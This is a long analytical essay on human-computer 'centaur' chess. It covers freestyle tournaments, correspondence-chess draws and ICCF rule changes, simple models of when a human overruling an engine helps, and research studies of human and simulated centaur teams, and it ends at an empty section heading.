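Nickel timed several engines on a four-core computer to see how long each took to choose the check. Stockfish needed three minutes, Rybka five, Komodo seven and Deep Fritz eleven. Houdini took 80 minutes, and even then it gave Black only a tiny advantage. But after Nickel played the check and the obvious moves that follow it on the analysis board, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. Half a minute later, it evaluated Black as more than two pawns ahead.

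Günes spent three and a half minutes on his move, so he had time to do the same. An engine's score of zero means only that it has not found an advantage for either side within its search. When two moves score zero, a person can help by choosing the more promising one and making the engine search from further along that line. Fuller had noticed the danger during those three and a half minutes, when his copy of Komodo began analysing the check. Stockfish might have played the check if left alone for the same time on a similar machine, in which case human involvement made Black's play worse.

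### A grandmaster with an older engine

A few months later, a small match in California tested whether a strong player could make up for a weaker program. On 19 July 2014 the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by the 2008 engine Rybka 3, played four games against Stockfish 5. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, Naroditsky put Rybka's rating at about 3050 and Stockfish's at about 3290. Each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Stockfish had no opening book, and Naroditsky could try out moves on his own computer at any time.

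He lost three games and drew one, so he and Rybka scored half a point together. Rybka was rated 240 points below its opponent and would have been expected to score 0.8 of a point out of four alone, so the result does not show that he improved on its play. Four games are far too few to measure his contribution, and Rybka did not play any games alone for comparison. But he would have had to add 240 points to make the match even, and nothing in the result suggests that he came close.

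His notes on the games record when he followed Rybka and when he overruled it. In the first game he blindly played its top suggestion on move 15 and later called that the decisive mistake. Rybka also missed an attack on his king that he had seen coming. By move 28 he had stopped trusting Rybka and rejected a better move it recommended. In the second game he correctly overruled Rybka on move 16. He then defended a blocked position for 40 moves, grew tired, and lost after quickly playing a pawn move that Rybka had briefly ranked first. In the third game he rejected Rybka's correct advice on move 15 and soon had a bad position.

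Naroditsky drew the fourth game by relying on his own knowledge. He played the opening he knew best, against Rybka's advice, and was pleased when Stockfish closed the centre, because he thought engines played such positions poorly. Stockfish then allowed him to lock the position completely, still evaluated its position as clearly better, and shuffled its pieces for about 50 moves until the rules made the game a draw. He thought afterwards that he should have tried to win. He had knowledge that both engines lacked, but he could not reliably tell when to trust it over Rybka's advice.

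### The last large tournament

Nickel hoped the Freestyle Battle would lead to an open tournament and a world championship match. InfinityChess held more freestyle events, and Alcala won a smaller championship on another server in 2015. The next large tournament was InfinityChess's Ultimate Challenge in April and May 2017, which again had $20,000 in prizes.

Zor, an engine-only entry, won the 2014 Freestyle Battle. The best centaur, a German player using the name Thomas_A_Anderson, came third. He wrote in Ozymandias' forum discussion *$20,000 ICUC* that he was third only because of the tie-break.

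Molina, again playing as Ozymandias, calculated performance ratings after 20 rounds and published them in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, by Ozymandias and Steamhammer. He had first checked which games people had really played as centaurs, because the server had mislabelled several, and corrected some results decided by accidents. Two engine-only entries, Zor and Soloman, had 2600 and 2594 points, and the three best centaurs had 2589, 2588 and 2587. These five entries were statistically indistinguishable, because the error on each rating over 20 games is close to 30 points.

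The rest of Molina's list is similar. Weighted by games played, the average rating was about 2494 for centaur play and 2491 for engine play. Comparing each entrant's results in the two modes is fairer, since most entrants probably kept the same computer and much of the same preparation. Of the seven who played at least six games in each mode, three had higher ratings as centaurs and four had higher ratings when they let their engines play. On average, the seven rated 4 points lower as centaurs, with a standard error of about 20 points. A centaur advantage as large as the 40 points of 2014 therefore looks unlikely, but one of 10 or 20 points could easily have gone undetected.

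The players disagreed about whether centaurs still had an edge over engines. Patrik Schoupal, whose rating of 2588 made him one of the top three centaurs, wrote in *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum exchange with Thomas A. Anderson, carldaman and Ozymandias, that people could no longer suggest anything the engines did not already see. He was considering giving up freestyle because he no longer enjoyed it. Jef Kaan, another entrant, had argued in an earlier part of *$20,000 ICUC*, with Anderson, Cumnor and Ozymandias, that he could play better as a centaur. He said that Stockfish still had positional flaws and that he could choose the suggestion, from several engines, that fitted his sense of when to attack. Molina accepted that centaurs were slightly better but called the gap "negligible", and he thought Kaan's two wins owed a good deal to his opponents' poor opening moves.

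Draws had become so common that any edge centaurs still had over engines was hard to see, as was also happening in correspondence chess. Molina put the draw rate in the Ultimate Challenge at 89%. At that rate, centaurs that won every decisive game against engines would score only 55.5%, slightly less than the centaurs scored in 2014. Thomas Zipproth, who developed an opening book for engines, observed that most wins came from errors in opening books or from games against a small group of weak entrants. The final places therefore depended heavily on who had played those entrants and who had avoided accidents. More than 90% of games were drawn in an engine tournament on the same server that August, and in Ozymandias' later posts in *$20,000 ICUC* Molina questioned whether such events still had any credibility. The server later suspended operations.

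### The verdicts after AlphaZero

In May 2017 Kasparov was still confident that a centaur with a suitable operator would beat the best engines. The AlphaZero paper appeared that December. *The Age of the Centaur is Over Skynet Goes Live* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced the paper's abstract and concluded that "the human now adds absolutely nothing to man-machine chess-playing teams".

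The paper did not test that, because neither AlphaZero nor Stockfish had a human partner in the games it reported. DeepMind had not released AlphaZero, so players could not try it as part of a centaur either. The match also showed that Stockfish could still be improved. Commentary quoted in the same post said that conventional engines did not understand blocked positions, the weakness that Naroditsky had used for his draw. But AlphaZero's victory made it less likely that a person would correct such weaknesses, because a program could now do so without human chess knowledge.

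A year later the pseudonymous writer Gwern reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thought engines were bound to keep improving until the human partner became a liability, and that anyone should have foreseen this. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes his estimate that the centaur era in chess "lasted barely a decade". Gwern added that it would have been even shorter if the tournaments had continued, though this is untested because those later tournaments were never held. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes engines as having been too strong for human partners for years, and reports that a program now chooses between engines.

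The tournament record supports only the conclusion that centaurs probably had a small edge in 2014, and that by 2017 it was too small for the available games to detect. After that, large tournaments no longer compared centaurs with engines. Engines have improved so much since then that a human probably adds nothing in games at this speed, but this is inferred from the engines' strength, and no centaur has played the games that would confirm it.

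In 2017, a match between centaurs and the same engines playing alone could have directly tested whether the humans helped. With nine games in ten drawn, about 500 games would have been enough to detect a centaur edge of 10 rating points, or to show that one that large was unlikely. The Ultimate Challenge had 781 games, but it wasn't such a test because its pairings depended on the standings and its entrants chose their own engines, hardware and mode of play.

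## Correspondence chess with engines

People are more likely to improve on an engine's choices in correspondence chess than in any other form of chess. Time pressure took away much of the centaurs' advantage in the 2014 Freestyle Battle, but correspondence players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation's rules (ICCF, 2026) require that players in rated online games get at least 150 days for 50 moves, an average of three days a move. The extra time should also help the person more than the engine. Alex Relyea, a commenter in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, argued that an engine plays little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, whereas a person can improve more with the extra time.

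The federation requires players to decide their own moves but lets them consult engines, databases and any other public source. A player may therefore think for a week and then reject the engine's move, or copy its first choice every time. Both count as ordinary entries and look the same in the score table.

### How the wins disappeared

A world championship final usually has 17 players. Each plays the other 16 once, with all 16 games running at the same time. Champions used to win many of these games.

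| Final | Years | Champion | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | Hans Berliner | +12 |
| 24th | 2009–2011 | Marjan Šemrl | +6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | Aleksandr Dronov | +3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | Jon Edwards | +2 |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | Ten players | +1 |

Edwards (2023) writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that Berliner finished three points ahead of the field. By the time of ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final*, Šemrl's lead was half a point. In ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*, Jacek Oskulski and Leonardo Ljubičić, the winner of the 28th final, each scored 9 out of 16 with two wins. Oskulski took second place by 71 points to 70.25 on a tie-break that credits players for the final scores of opponents they beat or drew with.

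Edwards's +2 score had less to do with chess than it suggests. He writes that one of his wins came from a clerical error, and by one account the other came from an opponent who quit the tournament. In the same final, only the last-placed player, Steffen Bock, won or lost more than two games. A commenter who checked a couple of Bock's losses with Stockfish found that the final positions were even, so Bock had probably stopped playing for reasons unrelated to them.

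*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and 10 wins in the 136 games of the 33rd final. All ten wins resulted from the death of Dronov, a former champion, in December 2023. The federation awarded wins to the ten opponents who still had unfinished games with him, and they shared the world championship. His other six opponents had already drawn with him. They also drew all their other games, so they finished half a point behind.

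Tansel Turgut's career shows the change. He won five games and lost none in the 24th final. In the 33rd, he was one of the ten champions without winning any games through play. Jouni (2023), posting in the computer-chess forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, believed that Turgut was using a machine with 256 processor threads. Two other future champions, Javier Ros Padilla and Angel Acevedo Villalba, drew their game in 15 moves by repeating the position.

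The 34th final began in December 2024. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), players had finished 54% of its games by 23 August 2026, and all of those games were draws. The 35th final should start in the second or third quarter of 2027. Despite the draws, entries for the championship's preliminary round rose by 23% in 2026.

Edwards attributes the draws to tools that nearly every strong player can now afford. An online database gives an engine's evaluation of every opening move, and endgame tablebases store the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. Players can also look up all their opponents' earlier games. In his view, neural-network engines made the biggest difference. When he used them to check his own best games from earlier decades, almost all contained serious errors, and many of the wins had depended on mistakes that a modern opponent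 would not make.

Draws are common below the top level too. In a group of ICCF's *S-Open/9-pr 65, 9th Webchess Open Tournament prel 65*, which began in June 2024, the top six players drew 14 of the 15 games among themselves. One of them, Fabrizio Senzacqua, was rated 1958, while the other five averaged about 2300. Under the standard Elo formula, his expected score against those five was about 0.6 points, but he drew all five games and scored 2½.

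### The federation's response

The ICCF has mostly continued to allow engines and has changed other aspects of competition instead. Its 2026 rules explicitly require every rated event to allow computers. Doren (2025), in *Report of the Rules Director*, records that the Rules Committee discussed a separate division without engines, but a majority did not support it. An engine ban would be very hard to enforce among people playing from home for two years.

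Under another change, adjudicators now judge a player's unfinished games on their positions if the player dies after making at least one move and has not already lost a game in the event on time. In team events a substitute can take over instead. If Dronov's ten games had all been adjudicated as draws, all 17 players in the 33rd final would have finished on 8 out of 16. The usual tie-breaks could not have separated them, since everyone would have had the same number of wins and opponents with identical scores. Under the rules, players still tied after every tie-break count as equal.

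Some organisers therefore add a tie-break that favours the lower-rated player. The open tournament in which Senzacqua played has one, and KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reports another in a world cup final for chess with shuffled starting positions. The open tournament uses ratings from the start of play, while the final used ratings from the end. Either rule produces a ranking, but a lower rating does not mean that a player did better in the event. The open tournament also limits each player to one draw offer every ten moves, which prevents the quickest agreements but does not make a level position winnable.

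Changing how games start is more promising. The 2026 rules set up a full world championship for the shuffled form of chess, where players cannot rely on known openings. Jef Kaan, who had defended centaurs against sceptics in 2017, described another experiment in Jouni's thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025). The plan was for strong correspondence players to start from set openings that favour one side, as in engine tournaments. Harvey Williamson, one of the entrants, expected 99% of the games to have a winner.

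### What strong players say they add

Edwards denies that he won the title by having the best computers. His machines were very powerful, but in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) calls his new opening moves and long manoeuvres "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He thinks engines fall short at long-term planning when the pawns are fixed, especially as the opening turns into the middlegame.

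Edwards gives two examples of opening moves that he found before the game began. The first was against Carlos Cruzado Duenas. A 2014 opening book gave only castling on move 21, and engines of the time rated it highest because it won a pawn. But castling led to an endgame in which each side had a queen and one bishop, with the bishops on opposite colours. Black could draw by blocking the dark squares, which White's bishop could not reach. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an endgame with rooks and opposite-coloured bishops, which he won on move 77. The engines could not search far enough to find that the first endgame was a draw and the second a win.

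The second example, against the Russian correspondence champion Evgeny Lobanov in 2017, suggests a different kind of help. On move 12 Edwards played a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece. White's answer was a bishop sacrifice four moves later, and Edwards says that people and machines had missed it because the move looked bad at low depth. The sacrifice comes only eight half-moves after the bishop move, well within the range of a 2017 engine, although judging the position after it takes more calculation. Edwards probably contributed less by seeing further than the engine than by making it spend time on a move that it would otherwise have discarded. (Anand reached the same position a month after the game ended and chose another move.)

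Edwards had prepared both moves before play started, so neither counts as a human contribution as defined here. Still, they show that people and engines working together can find moves that engines had not ranked first. Correspondence players can also use this method during a game, since they can investigate a move for days before making it.

Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion then ranked ninth in the country, described that method to Nastasio (2018) in *Talking modern correspondence chess*. He played out the engine's suggested plan for some moves, assessed the resulting position, then went back and had the engine analyse his own ideas. He also had it analyse moves that had come up in neither his analysis nor the engine's, working through a notepad in which he listed pawn, knight and bishop moves separately. The move he finally chose was not always the engine's top choice.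 Morrow, who was still using a computer from 2008, thought that copying a powerful computer's moves would bring a fairly decent rating but would not get a player to the top.

Morrow's account would be stronger evidence if he had compared his results with those of players who only copied engine moves. His success on an old machine suggests that something besides hardware was helping him, but that may have been just careful checking. He also expected the advantage to disappear, because draws were increasing and he thought players would soon be able to assemble a set of safe openings and never lose.

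### The long plan against Osipov

Edwards's game with Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final is his main example of planning that engines could not match. He chose an uncommon opening, a line of the Vienna Game, because Osipov had played inaccurately against it before and because it let Edwards maneuver his pieces for a long time behind fixed pawns.

By move 27 the structure was settled, and Osipov had begun walking his king away from the side of the board where Edwards was building pressure. Edwards made a four-step plan. The first step was to threaten a pawn advance on the other side, so that Black would push his a-pawn from a5 to a4. The other three were to make Black push the neighbouring b-pawn one square at a time, from b6 to b3. Edwards believed that if the pawn reached b3, he could line up both rooks on the g-file and overwhelm Black's position.

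The first step took two moves, and the second lasted until move 71. Edwards shifted his queen, rooks, bishop and knight back and forth until Osipov pushed the pawn to b5. By Edwards's count this took 37 moves, or 74 half-moves, while Stockfish's developers described its selective search at a depth of 50. An engine could have made each of these moves, but it could not have calculated ahead from the first one to the pawn advance.

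He also had to contend with the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Each pawn advance restarts the count, so the plan could work only if every step took fewer than 50 moves. Edwards believed he could also force the pawn on to b4, but that doing so would take more than 50 moves. He tried to open the position another way, but Osipov defended and they drew on move 119.

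The game is good evidence that a person can form and carry out a plan longer than an engine's search, but much weaker evidence that the plan improved the team's chances. If the third step needed more than 50 moves, the plan could not win under the rules, and an engine that scored it as a draw was right. Osipov may also have pushed his pawn because his own analysis showed it was safe, as the result suggests. As with ZackS's queen retreat, only replaying the position many times could distinguish between these possibilities.

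Edwards wrote that small advantages and long manoeuvres within fixed structures may be people's main remaining hope, now that neural networks evaluate positions so well.

### Steering or copying

Sceptics think the human has become the team's weak point. In later posts to *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), Peter Berger argued that, apart from clerical errors and deaths, the human partner is to blame for every decisive game. People try unusual openings, give the computer too little time or lose interest in a tournament that lasts for years. The player fourth on the rating list, an acquaintance of Berger's, had told him he would never lose another correspondence game.

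One example in the same thread is a game lost by Olita Rause, the highest-rated active player, who had recently returned to correspondence chess. Uri Blass found that her losing knight move on move 23 differed from Stockfish's suggestion. Jouni added that her next move was worse and that Stockfish found the problem in one second. Her choices in that game clearly made the team weaker than the engine. But a single loss by someone returning to the game is weak evidence about players who check every move, as Blass believed all the finalists did.

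Blass did not think the finalists were only copying, however. He expected them to play some moves that Stockfish did not suggest but also did not evaluate as mistakes. Many positions have several moves that keep the draw, so a player could reject the engine's suggestion 20 times in a game, with or without a good strategic reason, and still draw. Counting these disagreements would therefore not show whether the player helped.

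Morrow had been talking about how to beat strong opponents. In a comment under Nastasio's interview, Juan Molina, who had calculated the ratings for the 2017 freestyle event, argued that since no amount of work guarantees a win, a player need only make sure of drawing. He asked when anyone had last won a game at the top level. By the 33rd final, which started four years later, no one was winning games at that level.

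People's continued interest in correspondence chess also does not show whether players improve on the engine. Players may wrongly believe that they do, or they may enjoy the analysis whether or not it changes the result.

### Why draws cannot settle the dispute

Suppose a game between two players has a winner only when one of them makes a mistake serious enough to turn a draw into a loss. One player copies the engine and makes such a mistake in a share *p* of games. The other steers the engine's analysis and does so in a share *q*. Leaving aside the rare games in which both go wrong, the second player's expected score is

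expected score = ½ + (p − q)/2

If the copying player makes a losing mistake in 20% of games and the steering player in 10%, the steering player scores 55%, a lead of about 35 Elo points. If better engines cut these error rates to 1% and 0.5%, the steering player still makes half as many losing mistakes, but the expected score falls to 50.25%, a lead of less than 2 Elo points. Over a 16-game final, that lead adds 0.04 of a game point. If neither player made losing mistakes, the score would be exactly 50%, no matter how much better one player understood the positions.

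Ratings have the same limit. The higher-rated player loses points in each draw, so constant drawing brings everyone's ratings closer together, including those of players who work harder or understand more.

The results can still rule out a large advantage from steering. If eight of the 16 players who completed the 33rd final had steered their engines and the other eight had copied their engines' moves, the two groups would have played 64 games against each other, all drawn. If the steering players had had a 5% chance of winning each game, the chance of 64 draws would have been about 4%. Their advantage in that field was therefore probably less than about 16 rating points.

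Nobody knows which finalists improved on their engines' play. They would have drawn with one another whether all 16 did or none did. We also can't tell from their games how an engine playing alone would have scored against them. It might have drawn every game, or lost one in twenty to opponents who knew how to exploit its weaknesses.

### The experiment nobody has run

A direct test would match a top player using an engine against the same engine running without human help, over a period of months. Both sides would have the same engine version, hardware, opening preparation, tablebases and number of computing hours per move. The player could direct the analysis in any way, while the unaided side would always play the engine's first choice at the end of those hours. If the player used two engines, the opponent would need both, with a fixed rule for choosing between them.

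The openings would matter as much as the players. Almost every game from a balanced start would end in a draw. White would win almost every game from a start that heavily favours White, so the two sides would score about the same after playing both colours. The set openings in the new ICCF event could have the second problem if 99% of its games do produce a winner. The most informative positions are close to the border between a draw and a win, where a slightly better decision can change the result. Each side should play every such position once with White and once with Black.

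The test would take a long time with ordinary openings. If the two sides were equal, each decisive game would be like a coin toss, and one side or the other would win all of the first six about 3% of the time. If only 2% of games were decisive, it would take about 300 games to produce six. Nineteen players could play that many with 16 games each, but the last completed final took almost three years. Borderline openings would shorten the test considerably by making more games decisive.

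No recorded event comes close to testing people with engines against engines alone at correspondence speeds. The freestyle tournaments included engines playing alone, but at much faster speeds. Morrow took part in a 2007 correspondence match in which about 20 people with engines beat the former world champion Gert Jan Timmerman, who also had engines. That result measured the value of extra analysts and computers.

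An engine playing under a person's name could have provided a rough comparison. Doren reported that an investigation had led to the closure of six fraudulent ICCF accounts. The 2026 rules now forbid running several accounts, "whether run manually and/or automatically". Doren kept the details secret to catch other offenders, and he did not report whether any of the six had played automatically or how they had scored.

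## What the human partner supplied, and why it ran out

A person who plays the engine's first choice on every move adds nothing during the game. The person can contribute only in positions where they and the engine prefer different moves. Their contribution depends on how often they are right in those positions and whether the team can tell when they are.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose every decision has two options, one right and one wrong. The engine picks the right one 90% of the time and the person 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to go wrong where the engine does. In 100 decisions, on average:

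- both are right in 63 (0.9 × 0.7);
- only the engine is right in 27 (0.9 × 0.3);
- only the person is right in 7 (0.1 × 0.7);
- both are wrong in 3 (0.1 × 0.3).

The person and the engine disagree in 34 cases, and the team must choose between their answers each time. A perfect chooser would get all 34 right, bringing the team to 97%. Always siding with the engine gets 27 of the 34 right, or 79.4%, and leaves the team at the engine's 90%. The person therefore improves the team's results only if the chooser is right in more than 79.4% of disagreements.

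If the engine improves to 99% and the person stays at 70%, they still disagree in 30.4 cases out of 100. A perfect chooser could now reach at most 99.7%, and a chooser must be right in more than 97.7% of disagreements (29.7 out of 30.4) to beat the engine alone. The person objects almost as often as before, but is right when the engine is wrong in only 0.7 cases out of 100, down from 7.

The same sum can be written in terms of overruling. Let *s* be the share of the engine's errors that the chooser corrects, out of those where the person has the right answer. Let *f* be the share of disagreements with a correct engine in which the chooser wrongly sides with the person. The human contribution is then

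with the 90% engine: 0.07*s* − 0.27*f*

with the 99% engine: 0.007*s* − 0.297*f*

A person who corrects half of those errors and wrongly overrules the engine only 5% of the time raises the weaker engine's accuracy from 90% to 92.2%, but the same person lowers the stronger engine's from 99% to 97.9%. The person helps only if *s*/*f*, which is 10 in this example, is greater than the engine's odds of being right divided by the person's odds. That ratio of odds is 3.9 for the 90% engine and 42 for the 99% engine.

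In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Paolo Ciancarini and Remo Pareschi call human intervention an "asymmetric error channel". Once the machine is far stronger at choosing a move, a person has many more chances to spoil its choice than to improve it.

It is convenient to assume that the person and the engine make errors independently, but the results change if they tend to go wrong in the same positions. In the table, each one's accuracy stays fixed and only the rate at which both are wrong varies.

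| Engine alone | Both wrong | Disagreements | Perfect chooser | Chooser must beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% (errors never overlap) | 40% | 100% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 3% (independent) | 34% | 97% | 79.4% |
| 90% | 6% | 28% | 94% | 85.7% |
| 90% | 10% (every engine error shared) | 20% | 90% | No gain possible |
| 99% | 0% (errors never overlap) | 31% | 100% | 96.8% |
| 99% | 0.3% (independent) | 30.4% | 99.7% | 97.7% |
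| 99% | 0.6% | 29.8% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| 99% | 1% (every engine error shared) | 29% | 99% | No gain possible |

In chess, the person's and the engine's errors probably overlap somewhat, because a position that is hard for an engine is often hard for a person too. A partner who thinks differently from the engine is more useful than one who thinks like it, but this benefit is limited. Even if their errors never overlapped, someone choosing between the moves of a 70% accurate person and a 99% accurate engine would have to choose correctly in 96.8% of their disagreements to match the engine alone.

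Real chess positions offer more than two moves, several of which may be equally good, and some errors are much more serious than others. The model also omits that a centaur can choose by playing both moves out on the analysis board and letting the engine search again from there. Morrow did this in correspondence chess. It makes the choice more accurate, but most of the improvement comes from the extra engine analysis, which a program could also be told to do.

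### A person who only chose

In Althöfer's 3-Hirn experiments, a person chose between the moves of two chess programs, which separated choosing moves from finding them. *The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985) sets out the rules. The person stops the two computers when he thinks they have calculated long enough. He must play their move if they agree, and he may never play a move of his own.

In the first trial, Althöfer used two mid-range machines, Mephisto II and Mephisto III, and always chose the sharper of the two machines' moves. The team played 20 games against club players who were a good deal stronger than the machines, winning 7, losing 13 and drawing none. Whittington listed the later trials and their ratings in *AEGON NEWS*. Althöfer's own rating was about 1900 to 1950 throughout, so both programs were rated above him from 1989 on.

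| Year | Programs' ratings | Games | Team's rating | Gain over the better program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1500 and 1500 | 20 | 1720 | 220 |
| 1987 | 1800 and 1800 | 20 | 2100 | 300 |
| 1989 | 1960 and 2090 | 8 | 2250 | 160 |
| 1992 | 2230 and 2260 | 25 | 2500 | 240 |
| 1993 | 2250 and 2260 | 6 | 2400 | 140 |
| 1994 | 2230 and 2260 | 6 | 2550 | 290 |
| 1995 | 2450 and 2390 | 8 | 2525 | 75 |

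The last column averages about 200 points. Althöfer's website adds a 1997 team rated 2750 with programs rated 2550, according to a copy that mwyoung posted on a computer-chess forum in *3-Hirn?*. Althöfer (1998) reported a 5–3 win over the grandmaster Artur Yusupov in eight games with shuffled starting positions. In that version, each program listed several moves, and Althöfer chose from both lists.

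A player weaker than both programs could do this because they were about equally strong. To improve on either program, Althöfer only had to pick the better of their two moves more than half the time when they disagreed; he didn't have to find a better move himself. If two programs are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree in 18% of decisions, and each is right in half of those. Someone who chose correctly in 60% of the disagreements would raise the team to 91.8%, and a perfect chooser would raise it to 99%.

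These figures are weaker evidence than the steady gains suggest, because they compare the team's results with ratings the programs had earned in other games, and neither program played the same opponents alone. A performance rating over six or eight games can easily be off by 100 points, and Whittington himself warned about small samples. Still, the experiments isolated one skill that people could supply, which was judging between two programs of similar strength. Nickel's 2014 list of centaur strengths included the same skill.

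### Chess skill stopped predicting results

If the human's useful skill was choosing well between machines, being good at chess may not have mattered much. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested this by tracking the same people across centaur, engine and ordinary chess tournaments. In 2017 they collected the games from the official centaur and engine tournaments held until then, including the PAL/CSS series and InfinityChess events. They identified the players behind the aliases, kept only the FIDE members, and looked up their ordinary tournament games since 2000. The resulting sample had 112 players from 39 national federations, with an average rating slightly above 1800.

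| Kind of play | Games analysed | Draws | Average length in half-moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,929 | 39% | 80 |
| Centaur | 905 | 54% | 100 |
| Engine | 122 | 77% | 140 |

In ordinary games, rating strongly affected results, as expected. With the opponent's rating, the colour of the pieces and other conditions held fixed, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation in the data) was estimated to be about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose.

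In centaur games, the effect of rating on winning disappeared, though better players did lose slightly less often, by roughly two percentage points for the same 183 rating points. The estimate for wins is fairly precise and is hard to reconcile with an effect more than about a fifth as large as the one in ordinary games.

Krakowski and colleagues used Stockfish 10 to count unusually good and unusually bad moves. After adjusting for other differences, unusually bad moves were 0.16 times as frequent in centaur games as in ordinary ones, and unusually good moves were 0.42 times as frequent. This suggests that centaur play reduces a strong club player's advantage over a weaker one, because much of that advantage comes from blundering less often, and the engine catches most blunders whoever is using it.

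Players who had done well in earlier centaur events were still more likely to win. An increase of one standard deviation in a player's past centaur results raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points. The number of centaur games someone had played made no difference, but players who had used more kinds of engine lost less often. Chess rating had no visible effect on winning in these same 905 games. The extra draws cannot fully explain this, because past centaur results still predicted wins.

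The researchers interpret this as a new human skill in working with engines, unrelated to playing chess. That is plausible and fits ZackS's win, but past results could predict future ones for other reasons. Someone who had a very fast computer or a well-prepared opening book at one event probably still had it at the next. The analysis accounts for team size but not for hardware, opening books or hours of preparation. Nickel credited the early champions with advantages of this kind.

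The same problem affects the more surprising finding that the rating of a player's engine did not predict results either. Nearly everyone could get one of the top engines, and their average rating was 3155. The published model includes the rating of the player's engine but not the opponent's, so two entrants who both upgraded to a better engine would seem to have gained nothing. An entrant who switched to a much weaker engine could still have done worse.

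### Who won the tournaments

Krakowski and colleagues also found background information on 12 of the 20 winners of centaur and engine tournaments. Ten of those 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering and worked in one of these fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1994, an ordinary level for a good club player.

This supports the idea of a technical skill, but less strongly than it first appears. If most entrants were programmers, most winners would be too, and the researchers give no comparable figures for the losers. The other eight winners may also have been different. Three of the first seven PAL/CSS champions were teams with an International Master or a grandmaster, but the six rated players had an average rating of 1994, so they probably included few people of that strength.

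Strong players also gradually stopped taking part. In 2005 the players in centaur games were about as strong as those in ordinary games, with average ratings of 2462 and 2487. By 2014 the centaur average had fallen to 1928. The researchers think that strong players left because their skill no longer gave them an advantage. They also found no link between rating and centaur results from 2005 to 2008, before most of that decline, so the departures probably don't explain why they found no link overall.

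The evidence on engine play is much thinner, covering only 122 games from 2014 to 2016. The uncertainty around the estimated effect of rating on winning is about 16 times as large as the effect itself in ordinary games, so the regression cannot show whether chess skill helps someone prepare an engine. A Bayesian test favoured no effect. Players with better past results in engine events lost less often, but that link was no longer statistically significant in the 74 games for which the engines' ratings were available. The researchers looked for an explanation of how people add value in engine tournaments but found none, perhaps because competitors keep their settings secret.

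The study also does not measure the human contribution as defined here, because it compares players within each kind of chess and never compares a centaur's score with that of the same engine playing alone. Even if every centaur in the sample had been weaker than its own engine, some players could still have done consistently better than others, perhaps because they interfered less. The researchers date engine tournaments from 2014, but engine-only entries had been playing in the PAL/CSS events since 2005, so some of their centaur games may have had no human intervention.

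In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi draw on this study to argue that the human role moved from choosing moves to selecting, configuring and supervising engines, rather than disappearing. They call the shifting line between useful and useless human involvement a "dynamic complementarity boundary". The idea is reasonable, but the chess evidence for it is mostly that some people kept winning. Configuring an engine before a game also gives a person no reason to overrule it during play.

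### Simulated centaurs

Human tournaments have too few games to separate the quality of a team's moves from the quality of its choices. In *Modeling the Centaur*, David Shoresh and Yonatan Loewenstein avoided this problem by simulating the whole team. They replaced the person with a 1900-rated version of Maia, a neural network trained only on human games to predict the move a person would play. It matches real human moves more than half the time. Its partner was Leela Chess Zero, which had learned entirely by playing itself. Neither looked ahead, so each played the move its network rated highest.

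The opponent was Stockfish 11, limited to a search depth of one half-move. When Maia and Leela agreed, the team played their move. When they disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games, playing both colours from each of 500 opening positions.

The first experiment used a Leela network of about Maia's strength. The gains in the last column follow from the rating formula.

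| Who played or chose | Score | Elo relative to Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 | −36 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 | 0 |
| Expert manager, searching one half-move | 0.48 | +55 |
| Expert manager, best result | 0.50 | +71 |
| Trained manager | 0.54 | +101 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.80 | +311 |

Choosing at random gave a score between Leela's and Maia's, so having two different players did not help by itself. All of the gain came from how the manager chose.

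The expert manager was Stockfish 14, which scored both proposed moves and chose the higher-scoring one. Making it search much deeper hardly helped. At a depth of 15 half-moves, it would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself, but as manager it never raised the team's score above about 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest this is because the expert scores each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when in fact Maia and Leela will. It may choose a move that wins by force over one that wins slowly, even if neither Maia nor Leela can find the forced win.

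The trained manager learned from game results. The researchers took positions where the two players disagreed, tried each move, let the current manager finish the game with the same team, and recorded who won. They trained the next version on those results and repeated the process. The manager's input was the position without the proposed moves, so it had to learn which kinds of position suited which player. When the researchers examined its network, they found that it paid more attention to pieces under attack than to other pieces, so it had learned some chess. It paid no special attention to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's moves, which suggests that it was not predicting those moves.

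No simple rule captured what the manager had learned. The researchers compared positions in which it favored Maia with those in which it favored Leela, using features such as material, mobility and pawn structure. It tended to favor Maia later in the game and when the opponent had fewer pieces left, but every difference was small. A manager that used a fixed weighted sum of the features ended up always choosing the same player. A deep network that could combine them in more complicated ways scored 0.47. Human centaurs who said they knew when to trust an engine may have had a real skill of this kind without being able to explain it fully.

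The conclusion that chess knowledge is unnecessary needs qualifying, because the trained manager needed some knowledge of the game, though far less than an expert's. The players in Krakowski and colleagues' study also knew chess reasonably well, with an average rating above 1800, so their results are weak evidence about how a complete beginner would do.

### Why the gain vanished in unequal teams

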